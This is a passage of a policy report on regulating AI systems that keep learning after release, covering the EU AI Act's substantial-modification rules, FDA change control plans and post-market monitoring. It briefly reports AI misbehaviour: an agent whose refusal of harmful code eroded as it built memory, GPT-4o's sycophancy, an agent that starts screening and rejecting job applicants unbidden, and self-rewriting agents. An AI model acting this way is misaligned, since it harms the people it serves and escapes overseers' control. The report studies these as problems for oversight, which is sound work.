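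Wilf-Townsend also doubts that regulating companies would solve the problem. AI laboratories are a natural target for regulation now because they understand their models best and control what goes into them. If models learn in use, those with the most expertise could lose that control. If important changes happen after release and in the hands of users, rules about how laboratories develop models will have less effect on the outcome.

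How serious this is depends largely on where the learning happens. If a laboratory hosts every customer's version, it can log the updates, limit what the model may learn and withdraw a version that goes wrong, so a legal duty on the laboratory would address most of the danger. If customers run the models on their own machines, the laboratory may not know that a model has changed. The law would then have to apply to the customers, or restrict in advance how developers let their models learn. Wilf-Townsend mentions both possibilities, along with continuous monitoring of individual copies, which could require a regulator or developer to examine what people tell their AI systems.

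## When a changed system counts as a new product under the EU AI Act

The EU's one-third rule on computation applies only to general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, counts as a new system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that goes far enough beyond what the provider assessed before release.

### The definition and its two triggers

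Article 3(23) of the Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Retraining that made a credit-scoring system much less accurate for young borrowers would probably affect compliance. The purpose would change if a university took software assessed for marking exams and used it to select applicants.

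"Affect" is a vague word that can cover improvements as well as harm. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Daniel Schnurr points out that the definition is neutral about direction, so a substantial modification could turn a high-risk system into one that is no longer high-risk. On that wording, a large improvement in accuracy might count too. The recital that explains the rule, published online as the European Commission's *Recital 128*, is wider. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. A provider that moved its software to a new operating system and got identical results would have a good argument under the article that this was not a substantial modification, but a weaker one under the recital.

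A substantially modified system must go through a new conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, this applies even if the current deployer keeps using the system and nobody sells it on.

### Where the test comes from

The EU developed this test for physical products such as machinery and toys. The Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules, treats a modified product as new under three conditions, which CERRE sets out:

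1. The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Somebody makes the product available or, where the law covers this, puts it into service.

A factory that replaces a worn motor with an identical one has repaired its machine, but fitting a motor twice as fast may make it a new machine. Under the Blue Guide, companies may similarly treat software updates as maintenance if the updates do not affect compliance. If a modification requires a new assessment, the guide does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification does not affect.

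The AI Act's definition of substantial modification leaves out the explicit condition that the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. A regulator could read that condition back into the word "affected", since Recital 128 refers to the established notion of substantial modification. But the older test also assumes that somebody alters the product at an identifiable moment, and there is no such moment when a system learns from thousands of users.

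The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, an update is substantial rather than routine if it brings new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. For example, it might open a new way to attack the product or make a known attack more likely. CERRE thinks the AI Act's guidelines could borrow this method but not the thresholds, because the AI Act also covers matters such as bias and human oversight.

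### Learning that the provider planned for

Under a strict reading of this test, a system that keeps learning could count as a new product after each update. Article 43(4) therefore makes an exception for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

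A provider can determine in advance how its system learns and how far its behaviour may change, even if it can't know exactly what the system will learn. Suppose a credit-scoring system adjusts its weights each night as borrowers repay or default. The provider might specify that the system learns only from repayment records, that its error rate stays below 8%, and that the error rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points. If the provider had assessed the system across that range, a rise in the error rate from 6% to 7% would fall within the exception, while a rise to 9% would not. The general definition would then apply, and the provider would find it hard to argue that breaching its own limit had no effect on compliance. CERRE reads the exception similarly, as covering online learning only within the limits of the risk assessment.

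Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This fits a system that gets better at its existing tasks, but not one that takes on new ones. The usual argument that general intelligence requires continued learning is that a general system must handle tasks nobody foresaw, but the exception covers only changes the provider foresaw. A company that supplies credit-scoring software can plan for its scores to become more accurate, but the maker of a general assistant can hardly plan for whatever users will teach it. The recital does not mention model weights, so the exception could arguably cover an agent that adapts by keeping notes instead of changing its weights.

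Providers can also plan changes that do not come from learning, because the definition excludes any change foreseen in the initial assessment. A company could describe quarterly retraining in advance, much as US medical device makers can get a plan for future changes approved. But *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds it uncertain how the exception fits with the separate EU law on medical devices.

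Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI contained a similar exception. The law attached duties to an "intentional and substantial modification", a deliberate change that created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A change that came from learning after release was exempt if the deployer, or a contractor working for it, had determined the change in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation included it. Colorado relied on the deployer to foresee the learning, while the EU relies on the system's maker. The deployer knows its own data better than the maker does but usually knows much less about the learning method. Colorado's legislature changed the law in 2026, so the exception may no longer apply.

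### Who becomes the provider

If the original provider substantially modifies a system, it has to assess the system again. If a deployer or another company makes the modification, Article 25 makes that company the provider of the modified system. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. According to *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary by another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, distributors, importers and deployers may also take on a provider's duties by putting their own brand on a high-risk system. These rules don't depend on how much computation a change uses, so a hospital could in principle become a provider by changing a few settings.

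The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, adds detail on the original provider's duties to its successor. The original provider is no longer responsible as provider for that specific system, but it must hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. It can now be fined if it refuses. These duties don't apply if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

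These duties work only if the original provider knows about the change. CERRE finds no rule that directly requires the company modifying a system to tell the original provider, and a provider that sells access over the internet may know little about what its customers are doing. The exemption for providers that forbid high-risk use is also incomplete. A separate rule requires anyone who supplies a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help it will give, and that rule has no equivalent exemption.

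Article 25 is hard to apply when a system changes through ordinary use. If CodeBot were a high-risk system, it would seem wrong to say that a programmer who rejected some suggestions had "made" a substantial modification. For general-purpose models, the Commission suggests control over the weights as a factor. That factor would favor treating whoever runs the learning as having made the modification, but the Act does not settle who made it when the system is high-risk.

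### One hiring system and five changes

In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system to screen job applications. The vendor assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined profile of skills. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the vendor anticipated them all. The Act lists promotion as a separate high-risk use, and the vendor never tested the system with the new data or the video feature. The retailer would become the provider and need to carry out a conformity assessment.

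Most changes are smaller. The retailer might use the unchanged system for every job it advertises, from warehouse manager to accountant. The purpose would still be recruitment, and CERRE considers it unclear when expanding a purpose within one listed use becomes substantial. The Act's definition of intended purpose helps a little, because it includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies. If the vendor's documents limit the system to entry-level shop jobs, using it to choose accountants seems to change the purpose. It also creates a real risk of error, because the profile of a good shop assistant is a poor guide to choosing accountants.

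The retailer might instead retrain the model periodically on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system may become more accurate for some demographic groups and less accurate for others. If the vendor described this retraining in its assessment and tested for such shifts, the change was planned. Otherwise, whether the system counts as a new product depends on how much the results for each group have changed, which the retailer will know only if it measures them.

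The retailer could also use the vendor's settings page to change the weight of each criterion and lower the score needed for the shortlist. No code or training data would change, but different people would get interviews. Suppose 20% of male applicants and 10% of female applicants score at least 80 points, while 60% and 45% score at least 60. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 would raise women's selection rate from half of men's to three-quarters, but widen the gap from 10 percentage points to 15. Whether this makes the system fairer depends on the measure, so judging how the change affects compliance requires choosing one. The vendor presumably expected customers to use the settings, but it may not have assessed every combination.

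Finally, the vendor might replace the general-purpose model underneath the system with a newer version that significantly alters the system's accuracy. The vendor remains the provider, and the retailer has changed nothing. An assessment that mentioned future "model updates" without testing any would be weak evidence that the vendor had foreseen this one. The vendor may not control the timing if it rents the model from a company that updates it under the same name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023.

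A careful vendor would try the new version on a few customers first. CERRE points out that such a trial could count as research, which the Act exempts, or as use of the modified system, which could require a new assessment beforehand. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act allows such tests of high-risk systems under supervision, with a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved, but this procedure would be elaborate for a company that updates its software every week.

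### A permitted update that harms other systems

The definition concerns a change to one system, but organisations often connect several. CERRE describes a hospital with four systems from different vendors, each of which passed its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of major complications, or of death within 30 days, before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
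- System C monitors patients on the ward. It raises an alarm sooner for those with a high rating from A, and later for those with a low one, so that staff do not face too many alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Because the vendor declared this kind of change in advance, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score from A no longer corresponds to the same kind of patient. Suppose A used to overestimate the risk for healthy 80-year-olds and now rates them as low-risk. C will now apply its alarm threshold for low-risk patients to them, so it will wait longer before raising an alarm. C's vendor chose that threshold for a low-risk group that contained few people of their age. C may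 therefore perform worse even though nobody changed it, and D may pass the error on when it allocates beds.

None of the four vendors has clearly done anything that requires a new assessment. The connected systems arguably form a single larger system whose compliance has changed, but that larger system never had its own assessment, and CERRE finds it unclear where the modification took place or who would be responsible. Only the hospital can observe the whole chain, so it is the natural party to retest it, but it can do so in time only if A's vendor gives notice before the update, which a contract could require. Monitoring after release might also reveal the problem, though perhaps not before it had affected some patients.

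### Systems without an assessed starting point

A general-purpose system such as a chatbot usually has no initial conformity assessment and no narrow intended purpose, so the test for substantial modification has nothing to compare the changed system with. The rule about giving a system a new, high-risk purpose applies instead.

This rule works well in simple cases. If a company builds a tool that sends CVs to a chatbot and returns a ranked shortlist, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody altered the underlying model.

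Other cases are less clear. A company may license an assistant for all its employees, including personnel staff, who still rank candidates themselves but ask it to summarise CVs. Some also ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE gives a similar example, in which university teachers have an assistant write model answers and then mark students' work against them by hand. In both cases, a high-risk use may develop gradually without the employer deciding on it. A low threshold would make many employers and universities providers, with duties meant mainly for software companies, while a high one would let an employer get most of what a hiring system offers without any assessment, as long as employees typed the requests and made the final choice.

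The rule is harder to apply to agents. If a manager tells an agent to get a new warehouse running by June, the agent might advertise jobs, score the applications and reject the weakest, even though neither its maker nor the employer intended it to screen applicants. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this situation because the high-risk purpose emerges from the system's behaviour rather than from anyone's decision.

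In May 2026, the European Commission addressed part of the problem in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. This may help an authority classify the warehouse agent as high-risk. It does not settle whether the agent's maker or the employer became the provider when the agent began to score applicants, or how either could have completed an assessment beforehand.

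Continued learning would widen this gap. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertisements and technical documents. A company that advertised its assistant for screening applicants would therefore have given it a high-risk purpose from the start. But these documents are a poor guide to what a general system can do after a year of learning from its users, or to how those users now use it.

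### The incentive to assess broadly

A change that the provider foresaw is not a substantial modification, so providers have good reason to foresee as many changes as possible. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines who will pay to assess the system again. The vendor of the hiring system could assess it at the start for every kind of job, for regular retraining and for several underlying models. Its customers could then make changes that might otherwise turn them into providers.

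A vendor can reasonably assess future changes on its customers' behalf if it examines them properly. A vendor that tests its system on applications from both accountants and warehouse staff will probably assess the changes better than each customer could. The danger is an assessment that lists many future changes but examines few of them. CERRE replies that learning must stay within the limits of the risk assessment, since changes beyond those limits could create new risks. Recital 128 supports this by requiring the provider to have assessed the changes as well as determined them, so a line in the technical file permitting "continuous improvement" would not be enough.

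This reading of the law is convincing, but it depends on somebody checking the vendor's decisions. According to the European Union's amending regulation, among systems that are high-risk because of their use, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric ones. The vendor of a hiring system therefore sets the limits, judges whether its tests support them, and later decides whether a change has crossed them. An authority can review those decisions, but by then the system may have been ranking applicants for years.

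A provider could also exceed the limits gradually. Suppose each monthly retraining makes the hiring system half a percentage point less accurate for applicants over 50. No single step looks substantial, but after two years the loss is 24 × 0.5, or 12 percentage points. The definition helps here because it refers to the initial conformity assessment, not last month's version. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification.

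CERRE also wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems, and it warns that periodic checks would add to their costs. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or commented on the project, and such companies would benefit from a narrow rule. The concern is still reasonable, because some providers would leave known faults in place if every repair required a new assessment.

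### Dates, older systems and missing guidance

Under the EU's amending regulation, the duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit scoring systems. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices.

The legislators postponed the duties partly because technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Until those appear, providers have no agreed technical criteria for judging whether a change affects compliance.

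Under the amending regulation, if a provider lawfully puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it makes "significant changes" to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the test for substantial modification compares a system with its initial conformity assessment, and an older system may never have had one under the Act. Its provider could argue that learning in the way the original design allows does not change the design. If that argument succeeded, a hiring system released in November 2027 could learn from new applications every night for years and remain outside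 the rules, while a competitor that redesigned its old frozen system to make it safer might have to comply in full.

The Commission could resolve some of these questions in its guidelines on substantial modification, which *Article 96* (European Commission) requires it to issue but sets no deadline for. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* reported that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year. The draft on classification followed in May, but by early December the Commission appeared to have published neither guidelines nor a draft on substantial modification. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights among the latest steps, but nothing on modified systems. Manufacturers have more help with the parallel cybersecurity law, because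 the Commission has released practical guidance on it (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

CERRE recommends that the AI Act's guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not make a system a new product, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. It also suggests covering changes to an agent's tools, instructions, safety filters and human supervision, as well as to its model. A guideline limited to retraining would not cover agents that rewrite their own code, like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

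## Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed the idea of assessing changes in advance in much more detail than the EU has. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again.

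### From locked algorithms to planned changes

The FDA used to authorise only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and it reviewed later updates separately. This suited drugs and physical devices, which are hard to alter once they are on sale. But manufacturers can update software quickly and easily, as Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) write in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. A locked algorithm also cannot learn from patient data collected after approval, which may represent the population much better than the original training data.

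In April 2019, an FDA discussion paper proposed another approach, in which manufacturers would submit a list of the changes they expected to make and an "algorithm change protocol" for making them safely. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Under section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that follows an authorised plan.

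Section 515C binds manufacturers and covers medical devices in general. The FDA issued its detailed, non-binding recommendations for AI in final form on 4 December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The FDA's 2025 version divides a plan into the same three parts.

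### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, the manufacturer might retrain the model on more data of the same kind, make the software work with another brand of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients who were rare in the original data. The list should also state how often updates will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

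In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If the manufacturer cannot resolve the reasons a version failed, it must record the failure and not release that version.

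The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together, because changes that are safe separately may not be safe in combination. For example, one update might reduce false alarms by making an alarm less sensitive, while another extends the alarm to patients with fainter warning signs.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new application. If it releases the changed device anyway, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or its sale stopped. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's limits and tests before the manufacturer can use them, whereas the vendor in the EU hiring example alone decides its own.

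### A patient monitor from plan to update

The FDA illustrates the process with a hypothetical monitor for intensive care. Its software reads signals such as blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under its plan, the retrained model must reduce them significantly and keep its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) within a set margin of the original's.

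The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original device detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer tests the retrained version and calculates a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true change in sensitivity. If the range runs from 1.5 points worse to 0.5 points better, the update passes, provided false alarms have also fallen enough. If it runs from 2.6 points worse to 0.6 points better, the update fails, even though the best estimate is a loss of only one point. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test because the new version must not be much worse than the old one.

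Once a change passes its tests, the manufacturer updates the device's labelling, tells users about the change and documents it in its own records. It does not have to apply to the FDA.

In another version of the example, the retrained model detects instability as well as before but can now also predict it before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but needs a new application, because the plan did not include a method for testing predictions. The FDA also requires a new application for software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays and then learns to identify collapsed lungs from the same images. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the plan did not include it.

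The method of testing matters as much as the change itself. In a third example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer), so it too needs a new application. A plan allows little more than improving a device at its existing task by a method the FDA has already examined.

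### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used this option. Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may also not intend any changes significant enough to need a plan.

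About 90% of the plans included a list of modifications and 83% included a protocol, but only 72% mentioned an impact assessment. A hospital that wants to know how its device might change may therefore get an incomplete answer.

The FDA's guidance covers "continuous learning", meaning changes that software puts into effect automatically. It recommends that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates and discuss them with the agency early. But in all six of the guidance's examples, the manufacturer makes and tests each change, and the published figures do not separate automatic updates from manual ones. It is therefore unclear whether any of the 43 plans lets a device learn without a person releasing each version.

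One practical obstacle to such learning is that evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose that the monitor's manufacturer wants to be 95% confident that the true sensitivity is no more than two points below its estimate of 90%. The number of unstable patients it needs, n, comes from

1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) = 0.02

which gives about 610. A monitor that updated itself every night would need hundreds of new cases a night, or it would have to use the same cases again. Repeated use gradually makes a test less reliable, because developers learn which changes raise the score on those particular patients. The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

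### How a series of approved updates can make a device worse

A device can deteriorate even if the manufacturer tests every update. One cause is error in the tests. Suppose that a test wrongly passes an unacceptable update 5% of the time, and a manufacturer submits 20 such updates independently. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

The manufacturer can limit the total error instead of the error in each test. If it divides the 5% equally among the 20 tests, each may wrongly pass an unacceptable update only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of at least one wrong pass falls to about 4.9%. But each test would then need roughly twice as many patients to keep an 80% chance of recognising a good update.

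A device can also decline gradually when every test result is correct. If a rule allows each update to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates that follow the rule can take a device from 90% to 80%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before it. Comparing every update with the original device prevents this decline, because no version could then fall below 89%.

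Feng and colleagues simulated both problems for software that classifies patients as having a condition or not. At regular intervals, a simulated manufacturer proposed a new version and an approval policy accepted or rejected it. An acceptable version had to be better in at least one of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the software correctly clears), and could be up to five points worse in the other.

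Both measures can decline steadily under this rule, even though every update has to improve something. This happens if a manufacturer alternates which measure improves, even unintentionally. In the first simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update reversed the two. After two updates, both measures had fallen by 1.25 points.

In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the third, the manufacturer kept retraining the same model on a growing collection of data, so most updates were beneficial. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times and obtained these averages:

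| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall | Average sensitivity over time, growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Uninformative | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions and limit total error | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

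Comparing each update only with the latest version let about nine updates through in the first simulation, and sensitivity fell by about seven points. Comparing each update with the first version prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation, where the first version was so weak that a later version could lose much of what its predecessors had gained and still beat it.

The strictest policy did well in both. It compares each proposed version with every version approved so far and works within an error budget, which in the simulations allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals over 15 rounds. Each new set of tests uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the tests are far enough in the past. A related policy also restores some of the budget when a version proves better than the best one so far. It does not do this for approval alone, because a manufacturer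 could then regain budget by alternating between two equally acceptable versions.

In the third simulation, approving everything led to almost the same final sensitivity as the strictest policy, about 95%. But the strict policy took longer to get there, so average sensitivity along the way was almost ten points lower. Delaying approval of a better version also harms patients. The strict policy needs a limited time window too, because otherwise the error budget would run out and the policy would approve very little. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could examine the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

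The FDA's recommendation to compare each version with both the original and the latest one is better than either comparison alone, but it can still let performance decline over several updates. Suppose a plan allows a loss of five points in each comparison, and successive versions score 70%, 80%, 76%, 72% and 68%. No version is more than five points below its predecessor or the original, so all of them pass, even though the last is worse than the original. Comparing each version with every approved one would have stopped the decline at 76%, because 72% is eight points below the best. The FDA's list of questions for manufacturers mentions "previously validated versions, including the original version", so a careful plan could include this comparison. But the guidance sets no limit on total error across a series of updates.

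Section 515C does protect against a related problem, gradual drift from one product to the next. Manufacturers can often bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version of the older one from before any changes under that plan. This fixed reference also helps competitors. Feng and colleagues point out that manufacturers have sometimes changed products for no medical reason, partly because competitors find it hard to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

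### When the patients change too

The error limits in these simulations depend on the patients and data staying about the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a case in which the ranking of versions kept changing. The proposed versions were worse than the current one on average but better at times. The strict policy approved some of them during their good periods and finished with a sensitivity of 63%, whereas keeping the first version would have given 77%.

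*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that still limit error when the data shift. This is difficult because a change in patients is one of the best reasons to retrain a device. In Ferrario's example, an outbreak had altered the mix of patients, so the triage system needed retraining, but its earlier test results would have been a poor guide to the new version.

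For some devices, the correct answer also arrives long after the prediction. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer that the company GRAIL is developing. Researchers check its predictions against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. If the test were updated monthly, there would be about 30 newer versions before the results for the first version's initial patients were complete. The test may also influence the diagnosis, since a doctor who sees a positive result will look harder for a tumour.

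### Learning medical devices in Europe and Britain

In the EU, a medical device that learns can fall under both the AI Act and medical device law. Hogan Lovells is uncertain how the Act's exception for planned learning fits with medical device law. In the United States, a manufacturer with an authorised plan does not need a new application for a planned update. Because of this uncertainty, it cannot assume the same in the EU, even for an identical update.

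In one respect, the EU could more easily approve future changes in advance for medical devices than for hiring software. Outside bodies already assess many medical devices, and they could also examine the planned learning, as the FDA does.

Britain has moved closer to the American approach. In October 2023, its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, agreed five guiding principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada, and published them as *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They help manufacturers write plans that all three regulators will understand. But the principles are not legislation and, unlike section 515C, do not themselves exempt manufacturers from seeking approval for a change.

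Other countries may follow. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, completed *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the document is meant to help regulators develop their own rules and lists the main elements a plan should contain. Each country still has to decide what legal effect a plan will have.

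### Whether plans could work for general AI

A change control plan works because a device has a definite purpose, the manufacturer can list the changes it expects, and a test can show whether the device still serves that purpose. A general assistant has no single purpose. The monitor that learned to predict instability needed a new application because it had gained one unplanned ability. Continually learning unforeseen tasks is what would make an AGI general, but it might need a new application each time it learned one.

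A developer could instead list limits for the system and allow any learning within them. For example, a plan might require an assistant to refuse at least 99% of requests for harmful code and to stay below a certain score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The FDA's advice to set boundaries for automatic updates is similar. The refusal limit would have caught the coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment, whose refusal rate fell sharply as it built up a memory. But neither limit would have detected GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI's release tests did not measure.

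Adding more limits would reduce the number of such gaps but would make good updates harder to approve. Suppose that a general system has to pass 200 independent tests, and that a good update has a 99% chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing all of them is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%

Real test results would overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but the developer would still reject many good updates by chance. It could widen the margins, which would leave more room for gradual decline, or collect much more data for every test. If each customer's copy learned separately, the developer would also need to repeat the tests for each copy. The FDA accepts in principle that a device may adapt differently at different hospitals. Testing each copy is manageable for a ventilator with a few measurable outcomes, but much less so for thousands of assistants doing different work.

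The FDA has begun to consider these problems for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it stresses is neither guidance nor a proposed change in policy. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper draws on how doctors qualify and practise. A device would first undergo standard tests of its knowledge and safety. It might then be run on real cases without affecting treatment, or have its answers judged by clinicians, and later be re-evaluated periodically.

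This approach suits a learning system better in one respect, because a medical licence does not list everything a doctor may learn afterwards. But licensing also relies on conditions that may not hold for AI. A doctor's skills usually change slowly, and a doctor who develops a bad habit affects only their own patients, whereas an update to a widely used model could introduce the same fault overnight in every hospital that uses it. Examiners also have long experience of judging a person's other abilities from a good examination result, and much less experience of doing so for AI.

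Lenz, who advises device manufacturers, sees a possible role for change control plans in this scheme. However, Lenz notes that existing quality rules require new testing when a manufacturer changes a design, while the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct change. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The paper also leaves open how a manufacturer should set pass marks for a system whose answers vary. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

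A more modest extension would apply plans to particular products built on general models. A company that sells software for drafting hospital discharge letters could list a change of underlying model in its plan, then test whether the new version omits medicines or invents diagnoses. The software's purpose is narrow enough for this to work if the company knows when the model changes. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the law firm Katten's summary of the discussion paper, notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

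The discussion paper also raises the possibility that a model's developer could file information about the model with the FDA for device makers to rely on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. The FDA would approve changes to one use at a time. A company that offered the same model to the public as a general assistant, with no medical purpose, would not need a plan.

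## Monitoring, reversing and erasing what a system has learned

A plan approved in advance depends on a prediction of how a system will change, so once the system is in use, somebody has to check the prediction and undo any change that turns out badly. EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to make these checks and to report serious harm. Data-protection law may also require a company to remove what a system has learned about a particular person, which is usually harder than restoring an earlier version.

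### Duties while a high-risk system is in use

The AI Act directly addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of systems that continue to learn in use must design them to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must mitigate any loops that remain.

Suppose a credit-scoring system estimates that 12% of borrowers from one district will default, when the true figure is 5%, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. The lender makes no loans in the district, so the system receives no repayment records from there and never corrects its estimate. Its measured accuracy may still look high, because the lender sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it made. The lender could approve a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and let the system learn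 from the results, but it would lose money on some of those loans.

Detecting a loop may also require sensitive data, since a lender cannot easily tell whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group without data on ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, widened the permission to use such data. The permission had covered only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers deployers and providers of other systems, if the use is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

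High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires these logs to record events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification, but it does not specifically mention changes to weights or stored memories. A log of applications and scores alone would show that a hiring system had drifted, but not which update caused it. Providers must generally keep logs for at least six months, which is a short time for detecting slow drift. In that time, the hiring system in the earlier example of gradual decline would lose only three percentage points of accuracy for older applicants.

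The broadest duty is post-market monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This could reveal the problem in CERRE's hospital case, where an update to one system made another less reliable. According to Recital 155 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), monitoring is key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

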